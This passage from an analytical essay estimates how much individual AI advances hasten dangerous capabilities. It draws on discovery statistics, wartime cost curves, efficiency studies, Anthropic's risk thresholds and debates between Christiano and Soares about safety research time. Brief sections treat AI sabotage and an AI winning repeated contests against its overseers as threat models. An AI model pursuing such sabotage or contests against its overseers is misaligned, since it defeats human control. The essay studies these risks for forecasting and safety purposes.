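| 10% | 24 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 7.5 days | 0.9 days | 42 minutes |

With a low p, this behaves like the account in which advances add up and the lead lasts, but with a high p the lead vanishes, much as it would if progress followed its own trend. The group's preliminary finding that growth doesn't slow after a large advance fits a low p better, but it had too little data to rule out a high one.

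Studies of past discoveries provide some estimates of p. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count simultaneous discoveries across whole fields instead of collecting famous examples. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models in a shared database before publishing, so researchers can see when two teams worked on the same protein. That happened for 2.9% of proteins.

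If a missed discovery has a 2% to 3% chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. Clancy also describes two cases in which politics kept scientists apart. During the First World War, research topics in the two hostile camps diverged more each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

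These figures describe typical discoveries, but important ones attract more competition. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being discovered each year, which would cut the odds of a 20-year wait to 12%.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. Potter searched for other people who had pursued the same ideas and found some parallel effort for 105 of the inventions. For 72 of these, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The electric telegraph, the jet engine and stainless steel all had several inventors. The 105 include ideas that someone described in workable form but never built, and Potter couldn't always tell whether two inventors had worked independently. His numbers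 also don't measure how much longer the runner-up would have taken, so they don't give a yearly chance.

Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance only becomes clear later, because few people are looking for them. Chain-of-thought prompting may have been one when it was still a trick for a text game. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions of this sort and still shows many parallel efforts, though he calls this weak evidence.

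In AI, several rich companies pursue the same goals and hire from the same pool of researchers, so p is probably far above 10% a year for any method that obviously matters. Secrecy lowers p. If companies hide their methods from each other, much as the war cut scientists off from the other camp's journals, each may hold ideas that the rest would take years to find. Publishing or leaking one of those ideas could then speed up the field more than its discovery did.

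### Tanks, aircraft and the passage of time

ChatGPT's effect on investment matters only if investment speeds up progress that wouldn't have come anyway. Economists face the same problem with manufacturing. Costs tend to fall as a factory gains experience, measured by the total number of units it has made. They might also fall because technology in general improves. In symbols,

log cost = constant − b · log(total units made) − a · t

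where b is the effect of experience and a is the effect of time. In peacetime, production usually grows exponentially at some rate g, so the logarithm of total production rises in a straight line. Cost then falls at a rate of bg + a, and no amount of such data can separate the two parts. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be causing the extra production.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that the Second World War broke this pattern. The United States ordered weapons because its forces needed them, not because they had become cheap, and orders rose steeply and then fell. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling.

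In three sets of data, time alone accounted for 33% of the fall in labour per unit (mostly for aircraft), 60% of the fall in cost for more than 500 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. Experience accounted for most of the rest. Crediting the entire decline to wartime orders would therefore overstate their effect by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5.

This supports Conjecture on one point, since a deliberate push did speed things up, but it also supports Christiano's view that much of what follows a push would have happened anyway. The split varied widely between products, and in the contract data the effect of experience disappeared when each category had its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product. Factories mostly built fixed designs during the war, whereas AI developers keep changing theirs, so the proportions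 may not apply to AI.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

AI research has the same problem as peacetime manufacturing, because methods and computing power have improved together for years. Gundlach and colleagues got around this by training small models with old and new methods and measuring how much computing power each needed to reach the same performance.

Most individual improvements since 2017 were small, each saving less than half of the training compute. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the newer network design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

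Two changes stood out because their benefits grew with the size of the training run. One was the move from LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which can compare all the words in a passage at once and underlies today's language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. It corrected the earlier "Kaplan" rule by giving more weight to text.

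| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. If that is right, the Transformer alone was worth about four years of growth in compute, at 4.1-fold growth a year. However, Epoch AI pointed out that the researchers extrapolated the gains to scales up to about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and that the benefit of scale might change over that range.

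Data may have mattered more than model design in recent years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were small too, and they warned that careful selection of data may help large models less. They also thought the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their test couldn't capture.

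The two results are compatible. Patel and Han started in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and chose the best balance of model size and text for every run, so their result excludes the Chinchilla correction. Their data gains came largely from better filtering of the same public scrape of the web. Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by testing datasets against each other. Many human teams can do that too, so a single improvement in filtering probably has a small counterfactual effect.

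The Transformer is the better candidate for a discovery that changed when AI advances arrived, but its early value depended on the computing power available. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute. If someone had invented it in 2012, the gain would have been much smaller at first, and much of the benefit would have come only with larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that such methods are easy to overlook in small tests. Few people may look for one while computing power is scarce, but as large runs become affordable, more researchers can see the benefit, and less time would pass before someone else made the same discovery.

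## Which level is dangerous, and what a lost month costs

A discovery that saves the field a month of work matters only because it makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The formulas for time gained assume these capabilities arrive at a fixed threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is, and the thresholds people use in practice aren't all levels on one scale.

### Thresholds in use

Conjecture draws its red line at the first "lethal" AGI. It defines this threshold by its outcome, so nobody could confirm that AI had reached it until it was too late.

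AI companies need thresholds they can check in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has four in its July version:

- **Known weapons:** AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons:** A well-funded team could develop new weapons, with effects as bad as COVID-19 or worse, by using AI in place of a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred.
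- **Sabotage:** People rely heavily on AI and give it so much access that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

These thresholds require different skills, so an advance in coding might bring automated research closer without bringing the weapons threshold closer. The sabotage threshold also depends on how people use AI. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

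To count as "dramatically speeding up", the rate of progress must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If training compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

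A one-off gain may not bring a threshold of this kind any closer. On an exponential curve the percentage growth rate is constant, so AI never reaches the threshold. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate is kC^a, which doubles once capability has grown by a factor of 2^(1/a). That factor is 2 if a is 1, about 100 if a is 0.15 and about a million if a is 0.05.

### Which side of the line

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above 2x plausible.

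METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of the company's pace that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

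Better measurement would help, but the estimates are uncertain and close to the threshold of doubled progress. Mowshowitz listed successive estimates of at least 1.5, about 1.7 and about 1.9, the last of which included newer internal models. METR's interval for the last figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether progress has doubled, let alone in which month.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found a similar problem in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but didn't think the report's evidence adequately supported that conclusion. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, and Anthropic's judgment of what its models could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

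Anthropic also changes its thresholds. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and new weapons since the previous report. A company has good reason to improve a vague definition, but an arrival date calculated for one version of a threshold may be wrong for the next.

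### Smooth progress and abrupt danger

Steady progress can produce an abrupt danger when the danger depends on beating an opponent. Chess ratings are a simple example. If a player's rating is d points above an opponent's, and we ignore draws, the standard formula gives

chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is another logistic curve. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year and starts 400 points below a champion whose rating never changes.

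| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning most of 101 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | almost 0% |
| 6 | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 7 | −50 | 43% | 7% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | +50 | 57% | 93% |
| 10 | +100 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 16 | +400 | 91% | almost 100% |

The chance of winning a single game takes 16 years to rise from 9% to 91%, but the chance of winning the long match rises from 7% to 93% in two years, because luck averages out over many games. If a conflict between AI and the people overseeing it consisted of many small contests, the odds could shift just as quickly.

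If the AI needs to win only once, the danger begins much earlier. Over 100 independent games, the program has a 50% chance of winning at least once when it is still 863 points behind, 17 years before it catches up. The dangerous level therefore depends on how many attempts an AI gets, which depends on how widely people use it and whether they notice its failures.

In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues found that a model's time horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than at 50%. Success on a given task should therefore rise from 20% to 80% as the horizon grows 16- to 36-fold, which takes 14 to 19 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Companies release several models in that time, so people would probably get some warning, but not much time to pass a law.

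*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a sharper kind of threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads to k new ones on average. A thousand neutrons will almost certainly die out within a thousand generations if k is 0.99, but grow to about 21 million if k is 1.01. Adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly past 1. AI research would cross a similar threshold if its returns, r, passed 1.

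The supplement's other example is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but similar in structure. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. The supplement concludes that AI can probably cross such a threshold too, but that nobody knows how far away it is. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth curve, but it can't be used to calculate an arrival date.

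### Thresholds that move

A footnote in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes a saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The level at which AI becomes dangerous could fall in the same way, as cheaper chips and methods give more people access to a given ability. It could also rise, for example if people fix insecure software or get better at stopping epidemics.

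A moving threshold changes how much time a one-off gain saves. The table assumes that capability doubles every 3.6 months and that the threshold is now twelve doublings away.

| Threshold | Wait | Time gained from a one-off 10% advance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 43 months | 15 days |
| Doubles every 7.2 months | 86 months | 30 days |
| Halves every 7.2 months | 29 months | 10 days |

If the threshold rises half as fast as capability, the gap between them closes half as fast as it would with a fixed threshold, so the same advance brings the crossing forward by twice as many days. Shah's rule, that an advance saves only the time the field would have needed to make it, then no longer holds. If defences improve as fast as AI does, the gap never closes by itself, but an early advance might let AI cross the threshold.

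All this assumes that defences improve on a fixed schedule. If they improve because defenders use the latest AI, an advance also raises the threshold, and the gain shrinks back towards 15 days or disappears.

Anthropic's policy allows for some of this movement. It measures the threshold for new weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't shift each time a similar model becomes available. But the policy also recommends enough security against theft to stop the strongest plausible attackers who aren't part of a credible industry-wide safety regime, so the same model might need more protection if a hostile government became better at hacking.

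### From time gained to probability

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a month gained is best understood as a change in probability. Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance that dangerous AI will arrive next year, spread evenly over the twelve months. If every possible arrival date moves a month earlier, the chance of arrival before 1 July becomes what the chance of arrival before 1 August used to be. It rises by 40/12, or about 3.3 percentage points. In general,

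added probability ≈ probability per month × months gained

The increase is the same for any other date in that year, except in December, when it also depends on the forecast for the following January.

Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. If a 40% chance of AGI arriving is spread evenly over one year, that acceleration adds 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points to the chance that it arrives before a given date in that year. If the same 40% were spread over ten years, the acceleration would add only a tenth as much. An early push therefore matters more when forecasts put a lot of probability into a short period. In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that chance is spread evenly over the fourteen months, each month of acceleration adds 2.5 to 4.6 points.

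If dangerous AI is coming anyway, losing a month before it arrives does harm only if people would have used that month to become safer. Suppose new safety methods will be ready on a fixed date next year and will cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Losing a month adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the methods, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about half a point. If the methods also arrive a month sooner, the chance of catastrophe doesn't change.

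The calculation also works without a single threshold. Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die whose odds keep getting worse. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a month now and doubles every year as AI improves, the total risk over five years is about 41.5%. If AI is a month ahead of schedule throughout, the total rises to about 43.4%, because the five years then include one less month at today's low risk and one more at the much higher risk of year five.

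### Early months and late months

These calculations treat every month of safety work as equally useful. Christiano thought later months were worth much more, because people invest more in safety as dangers become more immediate, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they worry about. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe would be, though the average difference was smaller.

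That affects how much safety researchers lose from an early push whose lead partly disappears. In Christiano's example, AI progress speeds up by a year now, but dangerous AI arrives only half a year sooner. Safety researchers lose a year of early time and regain half a year of later time, so they break even if later time is worth twice as much. More generally, if a share q of the lead lasts until dangerous AI arrives, later time must be worth 1/(1 − q) times as much as time now for them to break even.

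| Share of the lead that lasts | How much more valuable later time must be to break even |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 100% | no amount is enough |

Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, though he thought he might later decide that even progress in 2023 had helped. He didn't conclude that people should speed AI up. Conjecture placed the change from good to bad nearer GPT-2.

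The value of the exchange also depends on when researchers get the time back. If research inputs grow on a fixed schedule, a lead shrinks fastest just after the push, so researchers regain most of the time while AI is only a little more capable than it is today. If the deadline is ten years away, that time may be worth hardly more than the time they lost.

A comment on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by the safety researcher Nate Soares, gives another way to value time late in AI development. The commenter guessed that each doubling of the period from when people understand the basic shape of AGI to when AI becomes strongly superintelligent might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the whole future. If that period is two years long, losing a month reduces the future's value by 0.03% to 0.06%. If it is ten years long, the loss is about a fifth as large. These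 percentages are small but apply to something very large, and they come from one person's intuition.

### The side-effects of safety research

Christiano also weighed the harm that safety researchers do by accidentally advancing capabilities against the good their research does. He first estimated that they supply 0.1% to 1% of the field's effort on capabilities. To get this range, he multiplied their share of all AI researchers (1% or 10%) by how much each advances capabilities compared with someone working on them directly (10%). He then multiplied the result by 10, his guess at how many times greater the harm from advancing capabilities by a month is than the benefit of advancing safety research by a month.

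In one month, safety researchers advance their own field by a month and capabilities by A × B months, or between 44 minutes and about 7 hours. Multiplying by C gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the benefit of their work.

C is greater than 1 because an earlier deadline cuts short every kind of preparation, not just safety research. A value of 10 means safety research makes up about a tenth of the useful preparation under way. Christiano expected C to rise as more of the world responded to AI.

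The disagreement over B, which others in AI safety put nearer 100% or even 1,000%, changes the result most.

| B | Harm as a share of the benefit if A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

With Christiano's value, side-effects are a minor harm. With B at 1,000%, safety research does at least as much harm as good, even if the field is small. His own final estimate was about 1%, after allowing for better chips and the other things that bring AGI closer.

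He also warned that if researchers give up 30% of possible safety topics to avoid side-effects, the field loses more than 30% of its output, because they crowd into the topics that remain. He thought that people who say a safety project does more harm than good usually doubt that it makes AI safer at all. A project that doesn't make AI safer isn't worth doing even if it has no side-effects.

The estimate doesn't cover people who deliberately advance AI in the hope of making it safer, which Christiano considered a much bigger issue. He thought OpenAI was probably harmful on balance. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm because it sped up AI less and had a more credible case for being safer than its competitors, but he was uneasy about its plan and wouldn't have pursued it himself.

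### Safety work that takes years in sequence

Soares argued that work can't make up for lost time, because some safety research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 go to five-year projects that many people can do at once, and the other 100 go to four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join.

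If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal in this example, even if researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange. Losing one year would do no harm, because the long projects would still finish just in time. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, losing a month raises the chance of failure by the probability that AGI arrives in the one month when the loss makes a difference. If the probability of arrival is spread evenly at 4% a year around that time, a lost month adds a third of a percentage point to the chance of failure.

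Christiano's exchange looks much worse on this view. If a push uses up a year and later returns half of it, the long projects have half a year less, no matter how productive the field is near the deadline.

Soares thought that studying the behaviour of existing models was easy to divide among many people, while developing a theory of how minds work was not. He compared the theoretical work to general relativity, and argued that a field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers to replace its concepts. He thought even 25 years would be fast for that.

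Christiano disagreed and said Soares hadn't really offered any evidence or argument. The historical comparisons show that some theories took years of concentrated thought, but not that alignment needs such a theory. The figures of 900 and 100 person-years are only illustrations.

Capabilities research has sequential steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up a field only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If AI companies run into this limit, the deadline moves less than their growing research effort would suggest.

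AI could shorten the sequence. If safety theorists gained the tenfold speed-up that Cotra estimated for Anthropic's researchers, 25 years of thought would take two and a half years. But the evidence of faster research comes mostly from well-specified tasks with checkable results, and developing the theory that Soares considers missing is not that kind of task. If AI speeds up capabilities research but not the theory, the deadline comes closer while the theory still takes 25 years.
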